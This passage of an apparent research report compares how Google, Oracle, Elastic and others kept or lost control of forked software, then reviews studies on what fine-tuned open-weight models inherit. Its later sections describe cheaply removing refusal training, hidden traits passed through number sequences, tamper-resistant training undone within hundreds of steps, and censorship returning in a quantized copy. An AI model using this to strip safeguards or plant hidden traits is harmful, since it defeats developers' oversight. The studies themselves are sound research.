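Developers of independent versions therefore waited about eleven weeks for the September changes and more than three weeks for the November ones. Bonggolto (2026), in *Android 17 QPR2 is here*, reported the November changes on the day they reached Pixels. The December release gave these developers easier installation of apps from outside the Play Store, new privacy controls and better multitasking (Keverenge, 2026, *Google releases Android 17 QPR2 source code*). They can expect the next full release in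 the second quarter of 2027, with Android 18.

Fewer releases also mean fewer merges for fork maintainers. Google's change does harm by making users of independent versions wait for features that Pixel owners already have.

People disagree about how much this matters. One commenter on LWN's *Google will now only release Android source code twice a year* (2026), which reported the same announcement, called it a "nothingburger". The commenter wrote that Google had published source about once a year for most of Android's history, and that quarterly releases had lasted less than two years. If that is right, independent versions have lost a recent improvement but are still better off than they were for most of the 2010s.

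GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android that runs mainly on Pixel phones, has made a more serious complaint. On 16 September, GrapheneOS (2026) wrote that QPR1 was the first release since Honeycomb, in 2011, in which Google gave app developers new interfaces without publishing the source code. Rudra (2026) notes in *GrapheneOS Isn't Happy With Google Over Pixel's Widening Head Start* that Google's own list of changes shows one new package of interfaces and revisions to sixteen others.

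GrapheneOS also disputes the claim that nothing has changed for security. It says some of the fixes Pixels received in September were for the standard Android code that every manufacturer uses, but weren't in that month's general security bulletin or the previews sent to manufacturers. If so, other phones would have had to wait until December for them. GrapheneOS is a single project with an obvious interest in the matter, and Google's list of interfaces can't confirm or refute its claim. Google may have released its monthly patches on schedule but left some fixes out of them.

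In June 2025 Google created a separate difficulty for independent developers by publishing Android 16 without the device-specific code that lets them build it for recent Pixel phones. *Rumour* (Holwerda, 2025) quotes the makers of CalyxOS, another independent version of Android, saying that this "seriously disrupts" their work. *Google is making it harder to build custom ROMs for Pixel phones* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that by August 2026 developers also had to request the code of the Pixel kernel, the layer between the hardware and the rest of the system, through an online form and then wait weeks for a download link. Google has to share the kernel's source because the kernel is based on Linux, whose licence requires it. Google has no such duty for most of Android, so it could lawfully delay that code further or stop publishing it.

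GrapheneOS has still kept up. On the day Google released Android 17 in June, GrapheneOS announced in *GrapheneOS has been ported to Android 17* that it had adapted its own version for every phone it supports. It had also adapted QPR1 before Google released it, but lacked permission to distribute the result. In the meantime, it added Google's newer drivers to the older system, which introduced a fault that made phones stutter and freeze. GrapheneOS says in *GrapheneOS has fixed the massive Android 17 QPR1 kernel performance regression* that its developers found the cause in the driver code and fixed it themselves. GrapheneOS is also working with Motorola on phones whose code Motorola will publish, so that it no longer has to depend on Google for the hardware.

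### The forks that lasted

Google's defences never removed forks from the market. Karhu and colleagues estimated that forked systems ran on 15% to 25% of Android smartphones in about 2017, after most of the moves described here. Amazon, which had no licence for Google's apps, held 10.9% of the world tablet market in November 2017. Its store had about 600,000 apps to Google Play's 2.8 million, which was evidently enough for a cheap tablet that people mostly used to watch, read and shop with Amazon. Amazon also did not need the manufacturers that had refused it, because it sold its own tablets.

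Xiaomi is the most useful comparison, because the same company made different choices in different markets. In China it sold phones with local replacements for Google's services, and did well. When it began selling abroad in 2014, it installed Google Play and Gmail on its phones under a licence from Google. Its engineers could build a working phone without Google in either case, but customers abroad would have missed Google's apps. Customers in China had little reason to, because government policy had driven Google out of the market and local companies had filled the gap.

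### What rested on code, services and contracts

Google's control over the code affected only later versions. Google could make an app's development private or withhold an update, but everything it had already published stayed free to use. A skilled enough team could reproduce much of what Google withheld, as GrapheneOS did by working out what Google had changed in some Pixel drivers.

Google's services gave it stronger control over Android, because manufacturers needed them for every phone they sold and app developers came to rely on Play Services. That control depended on customers wanting the services, so it was weak in China and over Amazon's tablets.

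The contracts extended Google's control to devices that had no Google software, but they bound only the companies that signed them. Amazon had not signed, so Google couldn't stop it from making Fire tablets, though it could stop six other manufacturers from making them because all six wanted the Play Store. The contracts were the only one of these methods of control that the EU courts ruled against. The judgment does not require Google to license Play Services to the makers of incompatible forks.

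It is hard to say how much control Google's contracts added beyond what its services already gave it. Google argued that they added little. Even without them, it said, manufacturers would have stayed with approved Android to keep its proprietary interfaces, and Fire OS had failed on phones for other reasons, such as the lack of the Play Store. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the Commission didn't have to work out what would have happened without the agreements, since it had other evidence that they shut out forks. That settles the legal question, but Google may still be right that its services would have kept most manufacturers on approved Android. The market shares that Karhu and colleagues report can't resolve this, because they date from before the Commission's ban.

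The original developer of an open-weight model can delay releasing its next version, much as Google delays releasing Android's source code. But it has no equivalent of Play Services unless other developers build their products around something it hosts.

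## Chromium, Java and the database forks: when steering held and when it failed

Google also leads Chromium, the open-source code inside its Chrome browser. Microsoft, Opera, Brave and Vivaldi build their browsers on Chromium, as OpenAI did with Atlas in 2025. The licence requires little more than copyright notices, and these companies need no agreement like the ones that bound phone makers. If Google steers them, it does so mainly by writing most of the code they rely on and deciding what stays in it.

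### Microsoft moves to a rival's core

Until 2018 Microsoft wrote its own engine for its Edge browser. The engine turns a page's code into what appears on the screen. On 6 December 2018 Microsoft announced that it would rebuild Edge on Chromium, and it released the new version on 15 January 2020. *Open at the Core* (Haese and Peukert, 2025) uses the switch to study what happens when a large company builds its product on a core that a competitor leads.

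They used difference in differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in a similar group over the same period, so that anything affecting both equally cancels out. For code contributions, they compared Chromium with Apple's WebKit and Mozilla's Gecko between 2016 and 2021. For the products, they compared Edge and other Chromium browsers with browsers built on different engines. They treated the thirteen months between the announcement and release of the new Edge separately, because Microsoft was still writing it then.

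Microsoft released a new version of Edge every 203 days on average before it moved the browser to Chromium, and every 53 days afterward. Just before the switch, Edge supported 17 features that Chrome lacked, and Microsoft dropped 16 of them. Edge gained more than 120 features that only Chrome had supported. These counts cover features for web developers, such as the ability to play a certain video format, and exclude toolbars and the AI assistant, which Microsoft still designs itself.

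Edge's market share rose by about 4.6 percentage points in 35 industrial countries. The gain came from smaller browsers and Microsoft's Internet Explorer, not from Chrome.

Haese and Peukert report that developers from neither Google nor Microsoft contributed 6% more after the switch. But their contributions rose relative to those of Google's own developers by 30% during the thirteen months of preparation and by only 1% after the release. The number of people reporting security vulnerabilities in Edge rose by 271% relative to Firefox and Safari, but Microsoft had started paying for such reports in August 2019, which probably explains much of the increase.

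None of this shows who decides what goes into Chromium. At least two reviewers must approve each change, and one of them must be a "code owner", a senior developer responsible for that part of the code. Haese and Peukert count accepted changes, so their data omits proposals the reviewers rejected.

The regression implies that on a typical day after the new Edge came out, Chromium accepted roughly 140 changes from Google's developers, nine from outsiders and three from Microsoft's. The Google figure is somewhat too high because it includes everyone with a chromium.org address. Even so, a company that wanted to take Chromium in another direction would have to replace a great deal of Google's work.

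The shorter release gap and the dropped features are better evidence of influence. The licence allows any addition, so Microsoft could have kept all 17 features, but it would have had to maintain them through each new version of Chromium. It chose the shared design instead, and nothing in the study suggests that Google forced it to.

Haese and Peukert also examined 13,740 AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Outsiders contributed more after a new company joined, whether a company or a community had started the project, and the increase lasted through the following year. Companies may well join projects that are already taking off, so their arrival may not have caused the increase. These projects also consist of code, such as machine-learning libraries, and their owners can merge outsiders' contributions. People who fine-tune Qwen publish a separate model instead, so the finding is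 weak evidence about open weights.

In a later essay, Haese and Peukert warn that shared cores can become "chokepoints" if the main sponsor's incentives change. By then, Google was already making a change that tested this warning.

### Manifest V3: who followed Google

A browser extension, such as an ad blocker, is a small program that adds a feature to the browser. Its manifest is a file declaring what it needs to do. Under Manifest V2, the second version of Google's format, an ad blocker could inspect every request the browser sent and decide whether to stop it. Under Manifest V3, the ad blocker gives the browser a list of rules in advance, and the browser applies them.

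Google says the new extension format is safer, because a malicious extension could use the old method to read passwords. According to Clubic's *Quels sont les navigateurs encore compatibles avec Manifest V2* (2026), even critics partly accept this argument. But Chrome guarantees each extension only 30,000 fixed rules, and a typical installation of uBlock Origin, a popular ad blocker, used more than 300,000. Its developer, Raymond Hill, offers a reduced "Lite" version for the new format. Brave and Vivaldi had a reason to resist the change because they attract users by blocking ads, while Google earns most of its money from advertising.

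Google's *Manifest V2 support timeline* starts in January 2022, when the Chrome Web Store stopped accepting new public extensions in that format. Google had disabled Manifest V2 extensions for all ordinary Chrome users by 24 July 2025 and removed the last ones from the store on 31 August 2026. It was also deleting the supporting code from Chromium. Neowin's *Google Chrome is killing all uBlock Origin bypasses* quotes Google engineer Devlin Cronin, who wrote in June 2026 that other browsers could continue supporting the format "if they so desire". But Google would not keep the code behind a setting that those browsers could switch on, so anyone who wanted the code would have to maintain it themselves.

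Microsoft kept the old format for about a year longer than Google. On 7 August 2026 Microsoft (2026) announced that it would finish phasing out the old format for consumers by the end of the year and for businesses in early 2027. It counted 58 old-format extensions that people still used meaningfully, and all but three had a version in the new format. The change reached users at different times. Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft Edge finally killed uBlock Origin for me*, describes losing the ad blocker in September and moving to Brave, while TecStudio's *Microsoft Edge avisa que uBlock Origin pode ser removido em breve* (2026) reported in November that other users had only received a warning. Microsoft surely had the resources to maintain the old code, and it had committed to the new format in 2020, so it followed Google more because it agreed with the change than because it was under pressure.

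Brave is a better test because it wanted to resist. In the forum thread *Some extensions suddenly turned off because they are "no longer supported"*, a reply on the company's behalf explains that Brave would have to restore the deleted code each time it took a new version of Chromium, and doesn't have enough developers. It instead supports four extensions (uBlock Origin, AdGuard, NoScript and uMatrix), and promises only its best effort even for those. Brave also has to distribute them itself because, according to the forum post *Google removes all MV2 extensions from web store* (2026), browsers built on Chromium mostly get their extensions from Google's store.

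Opera (2025) promised to keep existing extensions working as long as "technically reasonable", but stopped accepting new ones in the old format. It told Neowin in June 2026 that its position had not changed. But Hill had been waiting weeks for Opera to review an update to uBlock Origin, so Opera users may have a working extension that falls steadily out of date. Before Google disabled anything in the standard version of Chrome, Vivaldi said in *Manifest v3 update* that it would keep the old format only as long as Chromium did, and directed users to its built-in ad blocker.

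The developers of a few small browsers refused to drop the old format. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that Helium's developer plans to keep it for the foreseeable future and says that most Chromium browsers aren't forced to drop it. Chipp.in lists two more, Thorium and Supermium, whose developers put the deleted code back. Both are niche projects, and Thorium depends on a small team for updates.

These browsers show that Google could not compel anyone. They are weaker evidence that resisting is easy, because Cronin said that Google would remove the remaining code gradually and that much of it would work for a while. Each removal leaves the browsers that resist with more to restore. Google has shaped most of the Chromium market by declining to maintain code that Brave could not fully maintain on its own.

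### Java: a test and a name

Sun Microsystems controlled Java through a test and a trademark. The test, called the Technology Compatibility Kit, is a large collection of programs that check whether a version of Java behaves as the specification requires. A company could write its own Java without copying Sun's code, but it had to pass the test to call the product compatible with Java and to receive the rights that Sun attached to the specification. Sun owned both the test and the name, so it could set conditions on the use of each.

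The Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit that runs many open-source projects, ran into those conditions with Harmony, an independent version of Java that it started in 2005. Sun offered Apache the test on terms that limited where people could use the finished software. Apache could not accept those terms because its licence allows any use, and it protested in an open letter in April 2007.

Sun meanwhile published its own Java as an open-source project, OpenJDK, and offered the test free for versions derived mainly from that code. Oracle bought Sun in January 2010. That October, IBM, Harmony's main corporate supporter, moved its developers to OpenJDK, and Apache closed Harmony a year later. The test had helped bring independent developers back to Oracle's code.

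Owning the Java name let Oracle limit what others could do even after it gave up some of the software. In 2017 Oracle began handing the business edition of Java to another non-profit, the Eclipse Foundation, but kept the trademark, so the foundation renamed the software Jakarta EE. Oracle's terms also stopped the foundation from changing interfaces whose names began with "javax", so in 2020 the foundation renamed them all to begin with "jakarta". Programmers who wanted to move to the new version had to change every line of their own programs that used the old names.

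None of this stopped Google, which built Android partly from Harmony's code. Google didn't call the result Java or take the test. Oracle sued over the interfaces Google had copied, and in April 2021 the US Supreme Court ruled that the copying was fair use. Sun and Oracle could steer companies that wanted the name or the certificate, but Google's phones sold without either.

### Three licence changes and three forks

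Elastic, HashiCorp and Redis each published popular software under an open licence and later complained that other companies were selling services based on it without contributing enough. All three switched to licences that restrict competing services, but the new terms could apply only to new versions. Their rivals took the last version released under the old terms and kept developing it.

| Software | New licence announced | Fork | Main early backers |
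|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticsearch, a search engine and database | January 2021 | OpenSearch, April 2021 | Amazon |
| Terraform, a tool for setting up cloud computing | August 2023 | OpenTofu, September 2023 | Gruntwork, Spacelift, Harness, env0 and Scalr |
| Redis, a fast in-memory database | March 2024 | Valkey, March 2024 | Amazon, Google, Oracle, Ericsson and Snap |

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that houses shared software projects, now hosts all three forks. OpenTofu and Valkey joined it almost immediately, and Amazon transferred OpenSearch there in September 2024.

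Elastic tried something similar to Google's Play Services. In August 2021 it changed its client libraries, the code that programs use to connect to Elasticsearch, so that they refused to work with a fork. Unlike Google's proprietary library, Elastic's were open source, so Amazon copied them and removed the check. HashiCorp changed the terms of its online registry, where users find plug-ins for Terraform, to allow use only with Terraform, so OpenTofu's developers built their own registry. The plug-ins had open licences, and many came from cloud companies that were happy to list them in both registries.

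The backers of these forks also had the staff and expertise to maintain them. The companies behind OpenTofu initially pledged the equivalent of 14 full-time engineers, and estimated that HashiCorp had been using about five. Valkey's founders included people who had helped maintain Redis, such as Madelyn Olson of Amazon, and they released their first major new version, Valkey 8.0, within six months.

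Two of the owners then partly reversed course. Elastic added an open-source licence as an option in August 2024, and Redis did the same in May 2025. HashiCorp had not done so when IBM completed its purchase of the company in February 2025. The forks were probably not the only reason for the reversals, but they let customers get nearly the same software elsewhere on better terms.

The owners stayed in business, and Elastic's annual revenue grew from about $608 million in the financial year of its licence change to about $1.48 billion four years later. But Elastic had changed the licence so that it could dictate terms to Amazon, and it lost the power to do that.

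### Four conditions compared

Four conditions help explain why some owners kept their influence: whether they had proprietary complements (closed products that customers wanted along with the core), how fast the core changed, how much a fork cost to maintain, and whether a rich rival was willing to pay for one. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Core | Proprietary complements | Pace of change | Cost of a fork | Rich rival sponsor | Did steering hold? |
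|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android | Strong outside China | Medium | High | Amazon | Mostly |
| Chromium | Chrome's extension store | Fast | Very high | None; Microsoft joined | Mostly |
| Java | Test and trademark | Slow | High | IBM until 2010, then Google | Only over those who wanted the name |
| Elasticsearch | Easy to copy | Medium | Moderate | Amazon | No, against Amazon |
| Terraform | Easy to copy | Medium | Moderate | None; several smaller firms | Partly |
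| Redis | Few | Slow | Low | Amazon, Google, Oracle | No |

A rich rival threatens an owner's control only if it wants to leave. Microsoft had the money to fork Chromium but preferred to share the work. Smaller companies can sustain a fork without a rich sponsor when it is fairly cheap and their own business depends on it, as with OpenTofu. A complementary service protects an owner only if outsiders can't easily build a substitute, which is why Google's app store kept manufacturers from leaving but HashiCorp's registry didn't have the same effect on its users.

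The conditions also tend to occur together, so six cases are too few to separate their effects. Large, fast-changing software takes a lot of work to fork, and it usually belongs to a company that can afford to build complements.

The six cases are also not a fair sample. People write about a licence change when a dramatic fork follows, and about a platform owner when it is as large as Google. MongoDB, another database company, tightened its licence in October 2018, and no major fork appeared. Amazon launched a competing service that imitates MongoDB's interface, but MongoDB kept its developers and went on growing. Many small forks must also have failed without anyone noticing. We therefore cannot use the table to estimate how often tightening a licence works.

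### What carries over to model weights

Frequent releases give a developer much less control over weights than over a browser, because a downloaded model doesn't need regular updates. A user can stay on Chrome 138 to keep an old extension, but will get no more security fixes, while attackers learn of more flaws in it every month. The main drawback of staying on Qwen3.8-27B is missing the improvements in newer models.

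This also changes how much work it takes to undo an originator's decision. Brave has to restore the deleted extension code in every new version of Chromium, whereas a fine-tuner who trains away a model's refusals does the work once.

Continuing the original developer's work is far harder with weights than with code. When Redis changed its licence, the Valkey team had the full source of the last open version, the same code Redis's own engineers would have used to write the next one. People who held Kimi K2's weights when Moonshot tightened its terms for K3 had nothing comparable to work from. A model developer that tightens its licence is therefore unlikely to face a fork like Valkey and more likely to lose users to a different family of models.

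AI has rich sponsors, but they have little reason to adopt somebody else's old checkpoint. A company that can pay for a training run on that scale will usually prefer to train its own model and choose its own data. Users gain an alternative from either a fork or a new model, but Valkey kept Redis's commands, so customers could switch with few changes to their programs. A new family of models may use a different tokenizer and respond differently to the same prompts.

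Originators can also offer proprietary complements, such as hosted tools or early access to the next model. Elastic's experience suggests that the originator has to run these complements or keep them secret, since others can alter anything released openly with the model as easily as they could alter Elastic's client libraries.

An originator could also use Sun's method of testing derivatives and letting only those that pass carry its name. The tests could check, for instance, whether a model still refuses dangerous requests. Publishing the weights doesn't give away the trademark, so the originator would keep this control after release. A bank choosing a customer-service model might insist on one that had passed. Someone who uploads a version with the refusals removed would do without the originator's name, much as Google did without the Java name.

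## Experiments on what fine-tuned models inherit and what they lose

A developer that can't make anyone take a test may still hope that the behaviour it trained into a model will last without one. A model fine-tuned from Qwen keeps whatever Alibaba taught it unless the new training changes it. Researchers have tested derivatives of Chinese models for political censorship, planted odd preferences in one model and looked for them in another, and tried to undo safety measures. They have mostly found that what a model learns in its long first stage of training survives. What the developer adds afterwards, including most of the behaviour it deliberately chose, is much easier to change.

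### Why fine-tuning leaves so much in place

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model acquires its language, facts and skills by learning to predict text, often from trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). In post-training, the developer uses far less data to make the model follow instructions, refuse certain requests and answer in a particular tone. An outsider who fine-tunes the released model then trains it further, usually on even less data. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models get most of their core knowledge from pretraining and that this knowledge is hard to remove afterwards.

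Many people also limit the change by training only an adapter, often through low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A model stores its weights in large tables called matrices, and LoRA replaces a matrix W₀ with

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

where B and A are two much thinner matrices, r (the rank) is their width, and α sets how strongly they count. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, B and A contain 65,536 between them, or 0.4% as many.

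*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes Jain and colleagues' 2023 description of fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" around abilities that the model still has. An ability that seems lost may come back after a little training on a related task.

A small change to the weights can still alter behaviour a great deal. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples plus 30 censored answers about Taiwan from R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model. The resulting model censored its answers to 191 of 200 other questions about Taiwan, but scored about the same in mathematics and science as it did when trained without the 30 examples. It also began to censor Chinese topics that those examples had not covered.

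Fine-tuning leaves most knowledge and skill in place, but a few dozen examples can replace the way a model answers a particular kind of question. Anyone with the weights can also cheaply remove the refusal training that the original developer chose to include, and Casper and colleagues count thousands of text models that people have fine-tuned to disable safeguards.

### A pull back towards pretraining

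Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that post-training is fragile because it is so much smaller than pretraining. The better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits are needed to store it, so they measure how well a model fits a dataset by how far the model could compress it.

Ji and colleagues' theorem concerns a model trained on a large dataset (pretraining), then a much smaller one (alignment, meaning training to behave as the developer intends), then a still smaller amount of new data. As the new data grows, the model's fit to both older datasets worsens, at rates roughly inversely proportional to their sizes. If pretraining used 1,000 times as much data as alignment, the fit to the alignment data would worsen about 1,000 times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data. They call this effect elasticity and compare it to two springs joined end to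 end, where the same pull stretches the weaker one further. The proof assumes that the data follows a particular statistical distribution, which they name as its main weakness.

In the first of two experiments, they fine-tuned three Llama models on each of three datasets and saved every model at three points during training. They then trained earlier versions on the answers of later ones, and later versions on the answers of earlier ones. Training later versions on earlier answers produced a lower training error in all 27 comparisons, but the gap ranged from 0.096 down to 0.0002. Training error also depends on how predictable the answers are, which may explain part of the gap.

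The second experiment is more convincing. Two small models were trained on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of good behaviour (positive film reviews or safe replies) and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. The models trained on the most good examples had the best scores at first, but their scores fell fastest and ended up worse than the others'. The drop then levelled off. The initial drop was steeper in larger Qwen models and in versions of TinyLlama pretrained on more data.

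Because the second round of training directly trained the opposite behaviour, the experiment shows that people can easily reverse alignment, but not that unrelated training would also reverse it. The largest model in either experiment had 13 billion parameters, and Ji and colleagues say they lacked the resources to test the effect through a whole training process. A follow-up, *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), applies the idea to individual training examples and argues that those furthest from the aligned model's own predictions do the most to return it to its earlier behaviour.

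If Ji and colleagues are right, a model's original developers have their most lasting effect through pretraining, the stage they control least precisely. No one at Alibaba has read all the text in Qwen's pretraining data. Alibaba's staff mainly use post-training to set how the model should behave, and outsiders can undo that training with little data. Developers of derived models have the same problem, because their own changes are even smaller.

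### Chinese censorship in other people's models

Political censorship in Chinese models is a good test of inheritance because it is easy to recognise and developers abroad have a reason to remove it. *Exporting Ideologies via AI?* (Ito and Takaguchi, 2025) describes the rules behind it. Since August 2023, China has required public AI services to uphold "socialist core values". A standard from February 2024 adds a test that requires models to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set they should answer. DeepSeek and Alibaba trained this behaviour into their models, though their government left them little choice.

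Derivatives can inherit the censorship only if it is in the weights. A company can also censor its own service with filters that run only on its servers, and *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), which tested ten models, could not distinguish such filtering from censorship in the weights. Naseh and colleagues found that R1 still censored its answers when they ran it outside DeepSeek's service. But *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Amazon's hosted version of R1 answered 100 questions on China-sensitive topics much as Western models did, unlike the version DeepSeek released.

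The evidence suggests that Qwen2.5's censorship was added in post-training. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes training the base model, which has had only pretraining, to imitate the finished model's internal activity on harmless text. The imitation failed on politically sensitive questions about China but carried over to every other subject tested. If so, the censorship is the kind of late addition that Ji and colleagues expect to be lost first.

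Ito and Takaguchi put 300 questions to 25 models, using a test set that a Chinese standards institute and Fudan University had published for checking compliance. They searched the answers for phrases that signal a refusal or a reservation, such as "I cannot answer". The 17 Chinese models produced such phrases on 40.7% of questions, and four Llama models did so on 5.8%. Four models that Japanese companies had made from Qwen averaged 11.7%. Two of these never refused or hedged, one did so on 11% of questions, and one did so on 35.7%. The model with the 35.7% rate called the Uyghur independence movement "illegal, violent and destructive".

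All four models had been further pretrained on Japanese text, and Ito and Takaguchi could not tell why this removed the censorship from only two of them. They also withheld the models' names, so readers can't compare each one with the Qwen model it came from. Some of the refusals had little to do with China, because some of the questions ask for help with spreading false information. Llama 2 13B refused 21.3% of them. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) better separates censorship from general caution by adding 50 factually grounded claims critical of China. Ten of its 19 models handled these much like any other political claim.

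### What distilled models pick up

Distillation can pass on censorship through the old model's answers instead of its weights. DeepSeek made six smaller models by training Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 samples from R1. Naseh and colleagues tested all six on 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored and that three models from other companies did not flag as harmful. The six models censored between 0.15% and 0.30% of the prompts. DeepSeek-V3, the general-purpose model that DeepSeek used in making R1, censored about 13%.

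Naseh and colleagues chose those prompts because R1 censored them, so R1's 100% censorship rate on them exaggerates its contrast with the distilled models. But R1 also censored every answer in 66 of 96 topic categories on a fresh set of questions, so the distilled models had clearly lost most of the behaviour.

Other researchers found more censorship in the distilled models. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025), Rager, Wendler and colleagues searched for subjects that one of the six, a 70-billion-parameter Llama derivative, would not discuss. The model refused to help with topics including Taiwan, human rights and the Chinese political system, none of which the original Llama refused. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) also mentions an earlier study that found far more censorship in the distilled Qwen models than the 2025 paper reports for the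 full R1.

These results may be compatible. Rager and colleagues searched for refusals, and a search can find behaviour that is rare in answers to ordinary questions, whereas nine tenths of the prompts in *R1dacted* came from Reddit and Twitter. The Llama derivative presumably learned its refusals from examples in DeepSeek's training data, and it would not have needed many, as the Taiwan experiment showed.

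A case from July 2026 suggests that a model trained on another's outputs may not inherit its censorship when such examples are missing. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the company CTGT trained a model for financial reasoning on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash. CTGT then compared teacher and student on 152 pairs of prompts, each pairing a question about China with a similar one that didn't mention it. The company's own post, *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*, reports that the teacher's answers to the sensitive questions were seven standard deviations from what the researchers expected, while the student answered like gpt-oss, the American model it started from.

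CTGT tested only one pair of models and does not know why the censorship failed to transfer. It also sells distilled models to financial firms, some of which avoid models with Chinese origins because they fear inherited censorship, although CTGT says the models it sells don't use Chinese ones. The result is still plausible, because training on answers about option prices teaches a student model little about how to answer questions about Xinjiang.

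### Taking the censorship out, and finding it again

Perplexity, an AI search company, trained R1 itself further to remove its censorship. Its staff identified about 300 censored topics and wrote 40,000 prompts in several languages for the training. Perplexity's model card, *R1 1776*, reports that the new model reasons as well as R1. When Naseh and colleagues gave the new model their 10,030 prompts, it censored none. Other groups have reduced R1's political refusals without much harm to its abilities, according to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026).

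But the censorship came back in one quantized model. Rager and colleagues tested a 70-billion-parameter model that Perplexity had treated in the same way. At full precision, it answered questions on all the Chinese topics they tried, but an 8-bit quantized copy refused ten groups of topics, including the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. An engineer at Perplexity confirmed that the company had evaluated the full-precision model but was serving customers the quantized one. The company had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

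Rager and colleagues did not establish the cause, but rounding could explain it if Perplexity's training changed many weights only slightly. Suppose the quantized format stores weights in steps of 0.004, and fine-tuning raises one weight from 0.120 to 0.121. Both values round to 0.120, so the copy loses the change. One model is not much evidence, and most quantized copies probably behave like their originals. But someone who makes a smaller copy for home computers, as bartowski did with Qwen3.8-27B, could in principle restore what an earlier developer had removed without noticing.

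Refusals are also only the most easily counted form of censorship. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, R1 openly blocked only 12 of 646 sensitive topics, but it often left out or softened material in the answers it gave. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026) tested four Chinese models with the same 40 questions about 36 countries and Taiwan. On sensitive topics, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 switched to official Chinese positions in about a third of its answers, whichever country the question concerned. Asked how Australia sees the international order, it praised the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party. Across the ten most affected topics, the four models switched to official Chinese positions in 24% of answers in English and 59% in Mandarin.

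The author accessed the models through OpenRouter, which passes requests to various hosting companies, some of which may add their own instructions. The figures therefore can't show how much of the behaviour is in the weights. The study also didn't include any derivatives, but it suggests how a derivative's maker could miss an inherited viewpoint. A company that checks its model only with English questions about Tiananmen Square would not learn what it says in Mandarin about elections in Kenya.

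### Preferences hidden in numbers

A model can also pass on a trait through data unrelated to that trait. Cloud and colleagues showed this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model to love cats and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They removed any reply that contained anything other than numbers, fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest, and asked the student to name its favourite animal. The student chose cats more often than it had before the fine-tuning.

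In the standard version of the experiment, which *Mechanist* (2026) describes, teacher and student start from the same base model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that the effect appears most consistently in that case. One proposed explanation is that a model can't make some words more likely without also affecting unrelated ones. If a liking for cats makes the teacher slightly favour certain numbers, a student with the same internal connections may move towards liking cats when it learns to favour those numbers too. A model from another family has different connections, which would be another reason why CTGT's student didn't pick up DeepSeek's views.

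Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found the effect to be much more fragile than it first seemed. They mostly used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, with 10,000 sets of numbers for each animal. They varied the rank of the LoRA adapter, as well as the system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation) in both fine-tuning and testing. For the results below, they fine-tuned the student with Qwen's default prompt, which identifies the model as Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. The table gives the percentage of answers that mentioned wolves after training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher. Before training, the figure was 8.9%.

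| System prompt when tested | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 256 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Same Qwen prompt | 20.8 | 50.4 | 22.0 |
| Prompt naming ChatGPT instead | 18.8 | 19.9 | 15.5 |
| None | 12.9 | 12.9 | 10.7 |

Nief and colleagues found that the preference was strongest at an intermediate adapter rank, and that most of it disappeared when the prompt changed. It vanished when they trained all the weights instead of an adapter. They saw no effect in Llama 3.1, and none for dolphins at any rank. They conclude that this is an unstable way to pass on behaviour.

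Their title may make the effect sound less important than it is, because LoRA is a common way to fine-tune and many people never change a model's default prompt. Cloud and colleagues also reliably found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. OpenAI doesn't say how that service trains models, so outsiders can't tell whether those results also depend on LoRA.

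*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student model often picks up traits related to its teacher's, so testing only for the original trait can miss the change. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reviews methods for finding the examples that carry a trait. It also describes a defence that compares several datasets and keeps a trait from showing if only a minority of them contain it. A student can still learn the trait from any one of those datasets.

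In all these experiments, the researchers knew what to look for because they had planted the trait. An originator usually wouldn't know. Someone who generates training data with one Qwen model, then uses that data to fine-tune another model from the same base, might pass on a quirk that neither they nor Alibaba has noticed.

### Safety measures meant to survive release

Some researchers have tried to make an originator's safety decisions last. One approach, tamper-resistant training, prepares a finished model to withstand later retraining. O'Brien and colleagues review the published methods and conclude that several hundred steps of further training, or fewer, consistently undo them. (A step is one adjustment of the weights, made after the model processes a small batch of examples.) Their review leaves out TAR, one of the best-known methods, because earlier tests had found that it resisted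 fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent.

One research team tried to keep models from learning dangerous material during pretraining. The team trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, and for some of them it first removed documents that might teach a model about biological threats. A list of keywords flagged suspicious documents, and in one version a small classifier then reviewed some of those. The stricter version dropped about 8% of the pretraining documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

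The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests but much worse on questions about hazardous biology. They did no better than chance on the harder form of those questions, which kept them from comparing the possible answers. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, for up to 10,000 steps, to try to teach them the missing material. The models were still substantially resistant when the test ended, and their resistance had lasted more than ten times as long as that of models with safeguards added after pretraining.

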